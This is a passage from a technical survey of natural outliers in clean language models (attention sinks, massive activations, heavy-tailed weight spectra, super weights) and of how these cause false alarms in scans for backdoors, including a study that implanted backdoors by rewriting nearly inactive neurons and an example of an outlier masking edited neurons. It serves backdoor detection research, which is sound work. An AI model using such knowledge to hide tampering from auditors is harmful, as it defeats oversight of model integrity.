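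*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a stronger result for one artificial task. The model must return the average of the preceding tokens when a designated token appears, and zero otherwise. A softmax model can solve this task only by forming a sink, but a model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, can solve it without one.

### Heads that switch between dormant and active

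Real models contain heads that behave much like the solution to that task. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head dormant on inputs where nearly all its attention goes to the sink and active on inputs where it attends to other tokens. One head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code. Setting its output to zero made the model noticeably worse at predicting code but barely affected its predictions on Wikipedia text.

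On the active-dormant account, a high sink rate does not mean that most of a model's heads are useless, because a head can pass the threshold on one kind of text and do important work on another. This also complicates an audit. An auditor might expect a backdoor to look like a component that stays idle until a particular kind of input appears, but ordinary training produced that behaviour in the Llama example.

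### When sinks appear and what changes them

To study how sinks develop, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then became more pronounced, reaching a final rate of 18.2 percent. They appeared later and were weaker with a lower learning rate, and did not appear at all with much less training data.

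Weight decay had a larger effect. The sink rate was 15.2 percent without it and rose to 41.1 percent at a decay coefficient of 0.5, five times the default. At a coefficient of 5 the rate was nearly zero, but that model had hardly learned to predict text.

The training data can change which token becomes the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put the same token in second or third place in every sequence, that token became the sink. The position encoding method mattered much less, and sinks formed even in a model with no explicit position encoding.

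Shangwen Sun and colleagues used the same measure on their 7-billion-parameter models and found a sink rate of 46.0 percent in the baseline. Doubling the training data raised the rate to 63.3 percent, and the lowest learning rate they tried reduced it to 18.6 percent. They conclude that the sink rate is a rough indicator of how well training has gone.

They also found that few sinks form when attention heads are small or when the model trains only on predictions late in each text. When each head's query and key vectors had 8 dimensions instead of 128, the sink rate was only 4.1 percent, probably because such a small space leaves little room to separate the sink's key from the others. When the training loss covered only positions 2,048 to 4,096 of each text, the sink rate fell to 1.2 percent. Shangwen Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones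 are enough for the prediction.

### Do massive activations cause sinks?

In their 2024 paper, Mingjie Sun and colleagues also found that attention concentrates on tokens with massive activations. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026), the prevailing view is that massive activations are the main cause of this concentration. A plausible mechanism is that normalisation turns a token with a massive activation into a nearly constant vector, so a head can learn queries that match the resulting key whatever the text.

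Some experimental evidence supports this view. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that sinks generally weakened as massive activations shrank, although the trend was irregular. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) object that most such experiments edit a model after training. Such an edit usually changes both the direction and the size of the token's vector, so it cannot isolate the effect of size.

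Training new models avoids this problem. Shangwen Sun and colleagues recorded both outliers each time they changed the design or training of their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Change to the baseline | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm on outputs, input normalisation for queries and keys only | 42.0% | 92 |
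| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss on positions 1,024 to 5,120 only | 8.0% | 42,365 |

Most of the sinks remained after the three changes to normalisation that shrink massive activations. In the DynamicTanh model, which had the most sinks, the heads still used the first token as a fixed reference point but identified it differently. The last row shows enormous activations but few sinks. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together because of the standard pre-norm arrangement. In their account, massive activations act as a kind of constant parameter for the whole network, while sinks adjust the output of individual heads.

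The ICML paper also separates the functions of sinks and massive activations, but in a different way. It argues that both limit how much self-attention mixes information between tokens. Sinks reduce mixing among the ordinary tokens, and massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the rest. In one experiment, sinks still formed when the researchers suppressed massive activations entirely, as long as they also removed the sink token's value vector.

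Chen and Yao reverse the order of cause and effect. During training, the gradient that reaches the first token's value vector v₁ is

∇v₁ = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + a_T g_T

where a_t is the attention that token t pays to the first token and g_t is the gradient at token t's output. If each of 1,000 tokens gives the sink half of its attention and all the g_t are equal, the sum is 500 times one gradient. With evenly spread attention it would be about 7.5 times. A massive activation relieves this pressure through RMSNorm, which is the protective effect that the measurements of McClendon and colleagues fit.

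To test the idea, Chen and Yao trained Llama-style models of about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters with a modification they call V-scale. It replaces each value vector v with

v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a positive number that the model learns for each head. A long vector passes almost unchanged, but a short one, such as the sink's, shrinks further and sends back a much weaker gradient. The attention formula stays the same. Sinks persisted in these models, while the first token's activations became smaller, as Chen and Yao had predicted.

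The V-scale evidence is inconclusive because V-scale also changes what the model computes in ordinary use. It shortens the sink's value vector, which reduces the mixing between the sink and other tokens. According to the ICML paper, massive activations exist to reduce this mixing, so they might shrink in a V-scale model because they are no longer needed. Chen and Yao's account also does not easily explain the model in the last row of the table, which has few sinks but the largest activations, unless a few sink heads can create enough pressure.

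Sinks do not require massive activations, since several models have one without the other. A trained standard pre-norm model may still rely on massive activations to keep its sink keys constant, even though a model of another design achieves the same result without them. An auditor should therefore not treat a sink without a massive activation, or a massive activation without a sink, as a sign of tampering.

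### Gated attention

If a sink is a way for a head to produce almost no output, a model with a more direct way of doing so should need fewer sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave it one by multiplying each head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X is the attending token's normalised vector, W is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid σ gives numbers between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 shuts the head off for that token, no matter which tokens it attends to.

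Qiu and colleagues tried several versions in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token:

| Gate | Average attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On head outputs, one value per element | 4.8% | 94 |
| On head outputs, one value per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| On head outputs, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
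| On value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| On head outputs, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| On head outputs, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 |

The most effective gates vary with the attention head and the current token, and can close almost completely. The first of these gates also improved prediction, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found a similar result in their own model, where a gate for each head cut the sink rate from 46.0 to 6.4 percent, while a gate that ignored the input left it at 41.3 percent.

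The gate on value vectors is further evidence that sinks do not depend on massive activations. Qiu and colleagues say that the gate shrinks massive activations without reducing attention to the first token, but in their figures that attention falls by about a third, while the activations fall by 88 percent.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) connects gating with Chen and Yao's explanation. A gate on a head's output also weakens the gradient that each later token sends back to the sink's value vector, so it could reduce massive activations even if the attention pattern did not change. In a gated version of Pythia-410M, attention concentration, the gradient and massive activations all decreased together, so the experiment can't show which change came first.

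Very small models may not show the effect. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, failed to reproduce it in models with about 1 million parameters. But they removed almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective, which again shows that the architecture does not fully determine the sink.

### Learned sink terms

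Another design gives the surplus attention a destination that is not a token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models add one learned number b to the softmax denominator of each head:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s_k))

The effect is the same as adding an imaginary token with a score of b and a value vector of zero. If 999 real tokens have scores of 0 and b is 8, the imaginary token takes 75 percent of the attention and the real tokens' weights add up to only 25 percent. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to ordinary softmax followed by a gate:

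gate = σ(log Σ exp(s_k) − b)

In the example the logarithm is 6.9, so the gate is σ(−1.1), or 0.25. When the real tokens have high scores, the gate opens.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained matched models with and without this term. At 124 million parameters, the term reduced average attention on the first token from 6.0 to 0.5 percent. It also increased the length of the first token's value vector from 0.42 to 0.99 times the usual length, presumably because a short vector was no longer needed to keep attention on that token from affecting the output. At 350 million parameters, the imaginary token received 53 percent of all attention. Wang measured 34 to 48 percent in the released gpt-oss-20b.

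A learned sink term doesn't always remove the original sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found that gpt-oss-20b still has first-token sinks, especially in its middle layers. Their strength varies between layers, possibly because the model alternates between full attention and a local window that often excludes the first token. The paper suggests that the sinks remain because the learned term has no value vector, so it cannot supply a constant bias. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the small models of Gu and colleagues, a learned key with a value vector fixed at zero moved the sink completely away from the first token.

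*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a similar mixture. The learned term absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads but received little in others, where the first token remained the sink. Partly for this reason, the developers left the term out of their final design. Wang's low averages in small models are compatible with these findings, because an average over all heads can hide a few strong sinks.

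### What counts as normal attention

Current open-weight models use several of these designs. The gpt-oss models have learned sink terms, and Qwen3.5 has gates on its full attention layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3 has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69. Llama 3 and Mistral 7B use ordinary softmax without sink terms or gates. Some models with ordinary softmax are exceptions. Gemma 7B, for example, has heads in its early and late layers where each token attends mainly to itself.

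An attention pattern that is normal in one model family can be extreme in another. Nearly all heads in Llama 3 8B are sink heads, whereas a gated model may give the first token less than 5 percent of its attention. In gpt-oss-20b, the attention weights on real tokens total 52 to 66 percent on average, so a script written for weights that total 100 percent would handle them incorrectly. An audit with a baseline drawn only from Llama models could flag a clean gated model for its missing sinks. None of these studies included a backdoor audit, so this risk is an inference from their measurements.

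As with massive activations, a model's own base version is a safer comparison. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rates of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models they tested were within 1 percentage point of their base models' rates. In Mistral 7B, however, ordinary instruction tuning lowered the rate from 97.5 to 88.3 percent. A scan for triggers in attention patterns must allow for shifts of this size in clean models.

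## Heavy-tailed weights in untampered models

Ordinary training also produces outliers in the weights, which an auditor can look for without running the model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Researchers apply the term to a matrix's individual weights, to the norms of its rows or columns, and to its singular values. A matrix can be heavy-tailed in one of these respects but not the others.

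### Weights, neurons and singular values

A row or column norm combines all the weights of one neuron. Each row of W_gate and W_up holds the weights that feed one neuron in a feed-forward block, and each column of W_down holds the weights through which that neuron writes to the residual stream. Singular values describe the whole matrix. They are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 of them.

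Suppose the weights of such a matrix are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its largest singular value is then about 1.28. Adding 0.001 to every weight raises it to about 4.2, although each weight has moved by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Setting a single weight to 0.5 instead, which is 50 standard deviations, leaves the largest singular value at about 1.28.

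Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of the distribution of individual weights are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If one of 10,000 normal weights is 20 standard deviations from the mean, the kurtosis rises to about 17.6. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, the same outlier raises it only to 3.01.

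Stable rank measures how evenly a matrix spreads its stretching over directions. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If 100 singular values all equal 1, the stable rank is 100. If one of them is 10 instead, the stable rank falls to 199/100, or about 2. The participation ratio is a similar measure that depends less on the largest singular value. It equals (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where σ runs over the singular values. In the same example, it falls from 100 to about 3.9.

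The power-law exponent α describes how quickly large values become rare. Researchers usually fit it to the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of the weight matrix W, by assuming that their density in the tail is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 3, 1% of tail eigenvalues are more than ten times the value where the tail begins, and when α is 2, 10% are.

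Many recent papers estimate α with the Hill estimator, which uses the k largest of n eigenvalues:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_cut)

Here λ_cut is the next eigenvalue below those k. If the three largest eigenvalues are 8, 4 and 2 and the next is 1, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and α is 1.72. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change α.

### Heavy-tailed spectra in trained networks

The Marchenko–Pastur law is the usual baseline for a matrix's spectrum (its eigenvalues or singular values). It describes large matrices of independent random weights, whose eigenvalues stop at a sharp upper limit. Trained matrices have eigenvalues far beyond that limit. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation attributes this to correlations among the weights that build up during training. According to *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*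 (2019), nearly all large pretrained networks have heavy-tailed spectra, and smaller tail exponents go with better performance on new data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that even poorly trained layers rarely follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so a departure from it is a normal result of training.

Current language models fit this description. *Metis* (2025), a paper on training models in four-bit precision, found that a few singular values account for most of the sum of squared weights in the Llama 3 8B matrices it examined. The departure from randomness varies between parts of a model. In the three architectures that *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared, the singular values of query matrices departed further from the distribution expected for random matrices than those of attention-output matrices did.

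Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, measured participation ratios for the product of the query and key matrices in individual attention heads. Each head has roughly a hundred singular values, but the median participation ratios were 5.5 in Qwen2.5-14B, 6.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.9 in Mistral 7B and 7.4 in Phi-3-mini. The researchers chose the layers partly for their heavy tails, so these medians overstate the concentration in a typical layer.

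An auditor who deleted the directions with the largest singular values as suspicious would damage a clean model, because its performance depends on them. Shihab and colleagues deleted the top 1 percent of singular directions, which is two directions in a typical head, from the attention and feed-forward matrices of 9 to 12 layers in each of four models. On five reasoning tests, the models kept between 42 and 89 percent of their original scores. In all 20 comparisons, the deletions did more damage than matched edits in random directions did on average, and the difference was significant in 18.

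Shihab and colleagues also proved that a concentrated spectrum makes the attention scores heavy-tailed, under conditions that held in 28 of the 39 layers they checked. For tokens a fixed distance apart, the kurtosis of the scores is at least 3 plus an amount inversely proportional to the participation ratio. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median bound was 3.17, but the measured kurtosis was much larger. Heavy-tailed weights can therefore contribute to unusual activations in an untampered model.

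### Why spectra become heavy-tailed

One possible source of heavy tails is the randomness of training. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that the weights themselves can become heavy-tailed when each training step multiplies them by a random factor. For example, if each step multiplies a quantity by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the quantity usually shrinks, but ten 1.5s in a row make it about 58 times as large. The paper leaves the extension from weights to spectra to future work.

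Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, argue that this explanation does not match trained networks. In the networks they cite, the spectrum is heavy-tailed but the distribution of individual weights is not. Their claim concerns the distribution as a whole, so a network can still have a handful of extreme weights among millions.

Another hypothesis is that the tails come from the training data, whose own correlations often follow a power law. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept that data matter, but point out that different architectures trained on the same data have dissimilar exponents, which data alone would not explain. They therefore also attribute the tails to the model's structure. The eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to stay apart from one another. In their account, structure in the matrix weakens this repulsion, so the eigenvalues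 spread further out even if no individual weight is extreme. They predict a power law that an exponential factor eventually cuts off. This account best matches the observed combination of ordinary weights and heavy-tailed spectra, but it is a statistical model of a trained network and does not follow the training steps.

### How much the fitted exponent means

In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed the Hill estimate of the exponent α for every matrix in up to 499 models. Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which other developers made by training Llama 3.1 further, had nearly identical spectra with α ≈ 2.85, while Llama 2 was clearly different. They conclude that pre-training determines most of the spectrum's shape and later training changes it little. A model's own base version is therefore the best guide to what is normal, as it is for massive activations.

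The absolute value of the exponent is much harder to interpret, because the Hill estimator returns a number whether or not a power law exists. Zhang and colleagues set k to half the number of eigenvalues. For matrices of independent normal weights, the Marchenko–Pastur law then implies an estimate of about 2.1 if the matrix is square and about 3.0 if it is 11,008 × 4,096, the shape of the feed-forward matrices in Llama 2 7B. Neither random matrix has a heavy tail. Llama 3.1's estimate of 2.85 lies between these two values, so it is not evidence of a heavy tail on its own.

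Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, identified this dependence on shape as a source of wrong diagnoses. To correct it, they cut every matrix into overlapping submatrices of one fixed shape and fit the exponent to the pooled eigenvalues. They tested the correction on a pruning method that uses the exponent to decide how many weights to remove from each layer. After 70 percent of LLaMA-13B's weights were removed, perplexity was 414 with the correction and 2,029 without it. Both models are badly damaged, but the gap shows that the bias was large enough to affect pruning decisions.

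The choice of k also matters because it determines where the tail is assumed to begin. When the fit includes many eigenvalues, one outlier barely changes the exponent. For example, if a matrix has 4,096 eigenvalues, k is 2,048 and α is 2.85, making the largest eigenvalue 100 times larger lowers α only to 2.84. *Diffract* (2026) gives 1.5 to 5 as the range of exponents in well-trained models, but reports that a different estimator, based on maximum likelihood, performs well only between 1.5 and 3.5.

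Statistical tests often reject the power law. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested layers of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19, and either rejected a pure power law or found that one with an exponential cut-off fitted better. In the small transformers of *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025), a power law fitted significantly better than an exponential for only some matrices. These results are evidence against describing trained spectra with a single exponent, but the spectra can still have large outliers.

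Researchers also disagree about what a high exponent means. Hu and colleagues associate it with undertrained layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues associate it with overtrained ones, even though the two papers share two authors. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports a counterexample to the link between exponents and model quality. It compares a standard model with one that used DynamicTanh instead of normalisation. In the DynamicTanh model, 92.2 percent of layers had an exponent below 6, which the theory treats as a sign of healthy training, against 63.6 percent in the standard model. Yet the DynamicTanh model's prediction error was 27.9 percent higher. An unusual exponent can reflect a matrix's shape, the fitting method or the model's design, and an auditor would have to rule out all of these before treating it as a trace of tampering.

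### Super weights

A super weight is a single weight whose removal ruins a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, introduced the term after setting one weight of Llama 7B to zero:

| Change to Llama 7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
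| Super weight set to zero, its massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so a super weight's importance depends on its position as well as its size.

All the super weights Yu and colleagues found are in W_down. Most models had one to three, and Phi-3-mini had six. They write that super weights are "always in an early layer", but they list one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers.

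Super weights help create massive activations. Output coordinate j of the block is a sum of products X_k W_jk, where X_k is the value of intermediate unit k. The feed-forward amplification described earlier makes one unit very large for certain tokens. If W_jk is also large for that unit, their product dominates the sum and produces a massive activation in dimension j. The locations of super weights match those of the massive activations that Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured independently. The super weight is in row 2533 of the second layer in Llama 2 7B and in row 4743 of the fourth layer in Llama 2 13B. Massive activations appear in those layers, and the row numbers match dimensions that contain them.

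In Llama 7B, removing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75 percent. Restoring the activation recovered less than half of the lost accuracy (last row of the table), so the super weight must also affect accuracy in another way. One likely reason is that it affects the same dimension for every token, while the massive activation occurs at only a few tokens. Yu and colleagues also found that without the super weight, the models assigned much more probability to words such as "the" and to punctuation.

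A super weight may not stand out in its matrix's spectrum. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) rebuilt the matrix that contains Llama 2 7B's super weight from its largest singular values, and needed at least 1,500 of the 4,096 to recover that weight. A layer with no super weight gave similar results, so recovering a single weight generally takes many singular values. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) connects massive activations to the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates an entire module. The two findings are compatible because the direction that triggers a massive activation depends on several matrices acting together.

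### Later tests of super weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Predictions collapsed in all five models for which they used the published coordinates. Removing two weights raised OLMo-1B's perplexity from 13 to 47,951, and removing one weight made Mistral 7B's perplexity infinite. They also tested whether the locations depend on the input, and found that the same nine positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

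Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in W_down in five further models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, and saw no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal, but they chose the weights by size alone. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for a spike in both the input and the output of W_down. The result therefore shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, but it does not show that these five models lack them. The largest weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing it has no measurable effect.

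*House of Cards* (2024) found a similar weakness elsewhere in the feed-forward block. It identified the intermediate units whose activations become extreme when a model processes its start token, and called the rows of W_gate and W_up that feed them "massive weights". Zeroing these rows in a single layer disrupted Llama 3 models with up to 405 billion parameters. This shows that newer and much larger models can also depend on a tiny part of one layer, although here that part is a set of whole rows rather than single weights.

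Mixture-of-experts models may be less fragile. They replace each layer's single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small set of experts is critical to these models. Wesel (2025) searched several mixture-of-experts models for individual super weights and described the results in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*. All had candidates, but only the Qwen3 model stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed them. Its three critical weights were in the same experts that the earlier paper had identified. Some candidates appeared only with one particular prompt, so an auditor should test several inputs before concluding that a spike is permanent.

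Instruction tuning seems to leave super weights in place. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct as in the base models. An extreme weight at a position known from the base model therefore needs no further explanation.

### Rows of small weights and rarely trained tokens

Some rows of a clean model consist almost entirely of very small weights. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, counted the rows in which at least 80 percent of the weights were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude:

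| Model | Rows that qualify |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.02% |
| OLMo-2 | 3.83% |
| Phi-2 | 0.85% |
| GPT-2 | 0.48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.009% |

The share of rows that qualify is about 110 times as large in Gemma-2-2B as in Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma's 360,530 qualifying rows are spread across 163 of its 183 weight tensors, so they are not a defect in one layer.

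A fixed threshold exaggerates differences of this kind. If the weights in a row follow a normal distribution, 80 percent of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of zero, so the row qualifies when its standard deviation is below about 0.0078. With rows of 2,304 weights, the width of Gemma-2-2B, nearly every row would qualify at a standard deviation of 0.0072 and almost none at 0.0085. The overall scale of a matrix can also be arbitrary. Halving all the matrices that take an RMSNorm's output as input and doubling that RMSNorm's learned scaling factors leaves the model's output unchanged but could greatly increase the count.

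Tanveer therefore warns that the counts do not measure inactivity. A neuron with small weights may still respond to many inputs, and one with large weights may rarely respond. To find inactive neurons, an auditor has to run the model on varied text, because a component that is idle on one kind of input may be essential on another, as with dormant attention heads.

Token embeddings can be unusual because their tokens rarely appear in the training text. A token's input embedding receives a gradient only when the token appears. If it never appears, the embedding either keeps its random starting value or, under weight decay, shrinks. For example, with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, it would shrink to 5 percent of its starting size in 100,000 steps. In the output matrix, which scores possible next tokens, every token's row receives a gradient at every step because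 of the softmax. Some models use one matrix for both input and output, so gradients change even the embeddings of their unused tokens.

Such tokens can cause odd behaviour in clean models, as with the rare characters that fail to produce massive activations in first position. Tanveer's scanner, which tests rare and special tokens as possible triggers, reported anomalies in all five clean models in its first test panel. The anomalies involved rare tokens in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B, and special tokens, such as those that mark the parts of a conversation, in Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Tanveer did not measure how often these tokens appeared in training, so undertraining is only a plausible cause. Special tokens may also look unusual because they have a function that ordinary words lack.

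### Training recipes, precision and quantisation

The training recipe affects these tails even with the same architecture. Martin and Mahoney moved one small model through all the stages of their theory, from a nearly random spectrum to a heavy-tailed one, by changing only the batch size. Some recent methods use the exponent during training. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) gives layers with heavier tails a lower learning rate, and Hu and colleagues report that models trained with their corrected exponent have lower and more uniform exponents across layers. A clean model trained this way could look unusually regular next to one trained with a single learning rate.

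The choice of optimiser probably matters too, but the evidence is thin. Moonlight, one of the models in which Wesel found no super weights, was trained with Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. Wesel suggests that Muon may have prevented super weights, but did not train the same model with another optimiser to check. The clearest evidence on weight decay concerns its effect on massive activations, which does not show how decay changes the spectrum or the largest weights.

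Methods that reduce one kind of outlier can increase another. DynamicTanh greatly reduced the largest activation in Shangwen Sun and colleagues' model. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* reports that DynamicTanh consistently made weight spectra heavier-tailed, as measured by a lower power-law exponent. In a model with 64 million parameters trained on a million tokens, the average exponent fell from 5.37 to 3.14. The two studies used very different models, and no one has measured both effects in the same one. Still, an auditor should not assume that a model with small activations also has ordinary weights.

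Storing weights in 16-bit precision hardly affects the tails, since rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes an ordinary weight by at most 0.4 percent. Quantisation to 4 or 8 bits can change them a great deal. The simple scheme that Yu and colleagues studied divides the range from the smallest to the largest weight into equal steps:

step = (max − min) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Here N is the number of bits. If all the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and N is 4, the step is 0.029. Adding one weight of 1.0 increases the step to 0.157, and all the ordinary weights then round to either −0.1 or 0.057. Developers therefore often clip outliers or store them separately. Yu and colleagues clip most of them but restore the super weight at full precision, so they can use one step size for much larger blocks of weights without ruining the model.

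Clipping and rounding during quantisation change the statistics that a weight scan computes. Clipping lowers the largest weight and the kurtosis. Rounding to multiples of 0.02 turns every weight below 0.01 in magnitude into zero, so a matrix can gain thousands of zeros that training did not produce. An auditor who compares a quantised checkpoint with full-precision clean models may be measuring the effects of compression, and should first convert the clean models to the same format.

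## What a false-positive rate means

A natural outlier becomes a false alarm only when a scan flags the checkpoint because of it. A typical scan computes a statistic for every neuron, layer or token and standardises each value against values the auditor takes as normal. It then uses the most extreme result as the checkpoint's score and flags the checkpoint if that score exceeds a threshold.

### From a statistic to a verdict

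Some scans compare each neuron with the others in its layer, so they require no other model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors by rewriting a few nearly inactive neurons, then tested ways to find them. One of their scores measures how far each neuron's weights are from the typical values in its layer and keeps the largest deviation. Other scans compare the checkpoint with a null population of clean models. Khilar's scan does this for each token.

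A neuron can lie far outside the range of its layer and still be ordinary if most clean models have one like it. The threshold for an alarm should therefore come from the scores of whole clean checkpoints, even when the scan standardises within a layer.

Keeping only the maximum makes false alarms much more likely. If each of m neurons in a clean layer independently has a chance p of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does is

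1 − (1 − p)^m

If each of the 12,288 neurons in a clean layer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance, p, of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm in that layer is 71 percent. Even if the neurons are not independent, this chance cannot exceed the number of neurons times p. An auditor who wants a false alarm in at most 1 percent of clean layers can therefore require p to be below 0.01/12,288, or about 1 in 1.2 million. Scanning 32 independent layers at 1 percent each would still produce a false alarm in about 28 percent of clean models.

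### How many extreme values a clean layer contains

To find the threshold that gives a particular p, the auditor needs to know the shape of the distribution. Consider a layer of 12,288 neurons, similar in size to the last feed-forward layer of the 8-billion-parameter model that Zeng and colleagues edited. Suppose the statistic has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It might follow a normal curve, or it might follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails. Dividing that distribution by √3 gives it the same variance as the normal curve. The share of its values that exceed z in size is then

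1 − (2/π) · (arctan z + z / (1 + z²))

The two distributions give very different numbers of extreme neurons:

| | Normal | Scaled t |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons expected beyond 3 | 33 | 170 |
| Neurons expected beyond 6 | 0.00002 | 23 |
| Typical (median) largest value | 4.0 | 20 |
| Threshold for a false alarm in 1% of clean layers | 4.9 | 80 |

The last two rows assume independent neurons. An auditor who assumed a normal distribution and set the threshold at 4.9 would find more than 40 neurons beyond it in a typical clean, heavy-tailed layer. Checking the standard deviation would not reveal the problem, since it is 1 in both cases.

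Real statistics may not follow this t distribution, but some scan scores are clearly not normally distributed. The Harry Potter experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* produced 512 scores. If they had been normally distributed, the highest would typically have been about 3.0, but a harmless string of numbers ranked first with a score of at least 7.40.

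### Masking and robust statistics

Statisticians call the effect described earlier, in which one huge outlier inflates the standard deviation and hides smaller ones, masking. Suppose a backdoor has raised seven of the 12,288 values to 8 and one natural outlier equals 1,000. The standard deviation then rises from 1 to about 9.1, and the seven edited neurons have z-scores of only 0.9.

The outlier's z-score is about 110. In a layer of this size, no z-score can exceed about 111, because a larger outlier increases the standard deviation in proportion. This limit is much lower in small groups. If an auditor includes the suspect model when computing the average and standard deviation of ten models, no z-score can exceed 2.85, so an alarm threshold of 3 will never be reached.

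The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids masking. It is the median distance of the values from their own median:

MAD = median of |x − median(x)|

For a normal distribution, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation, so a robust z-score is (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD). One huge value hardly changes the median or the MAD, so the edited neurons in the example have robust z-scores of about 8 with or without the natural outlier. The method tolerates outliers as long as they make up less than half of the values.

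Using the median absolute deviation (MAD) does not make a heavy-tailed distribution normal, and it can increase the number of alarms. In the scaled t distribution, most values are closer to the centre than under a normal curve with the same variance, so 1.4826 × MAD is only 0.65, compared with a standard deviation of 1. As a result, about 520 neurons in the clean layer have robust z-scores beyond 3, compared with 170 for ordinary z-scores, and 80 are beyond 6, compared with 23. The MAD also fails when more than half of the values are identical, because it is then zero. This can happen in a scan of the weight difference if fine-tuning left most weights unchanged.

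Zeng and colleagues used a largest-deviation score that standardises with medians, which makes it a robust maximum. On its own, the score wrongly flagged 14 of 31 clean models, or 45 percent. This shows that a robust statistic can still have a high false-positive rate, though it doesn't show whether natural outliers caused the alarms.

### What a small clean sample can prove

Researchers often have only a few clean models from which to estimate a false-positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent clean models is (1 − f)^n. The 95 percent upper confidence limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

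f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

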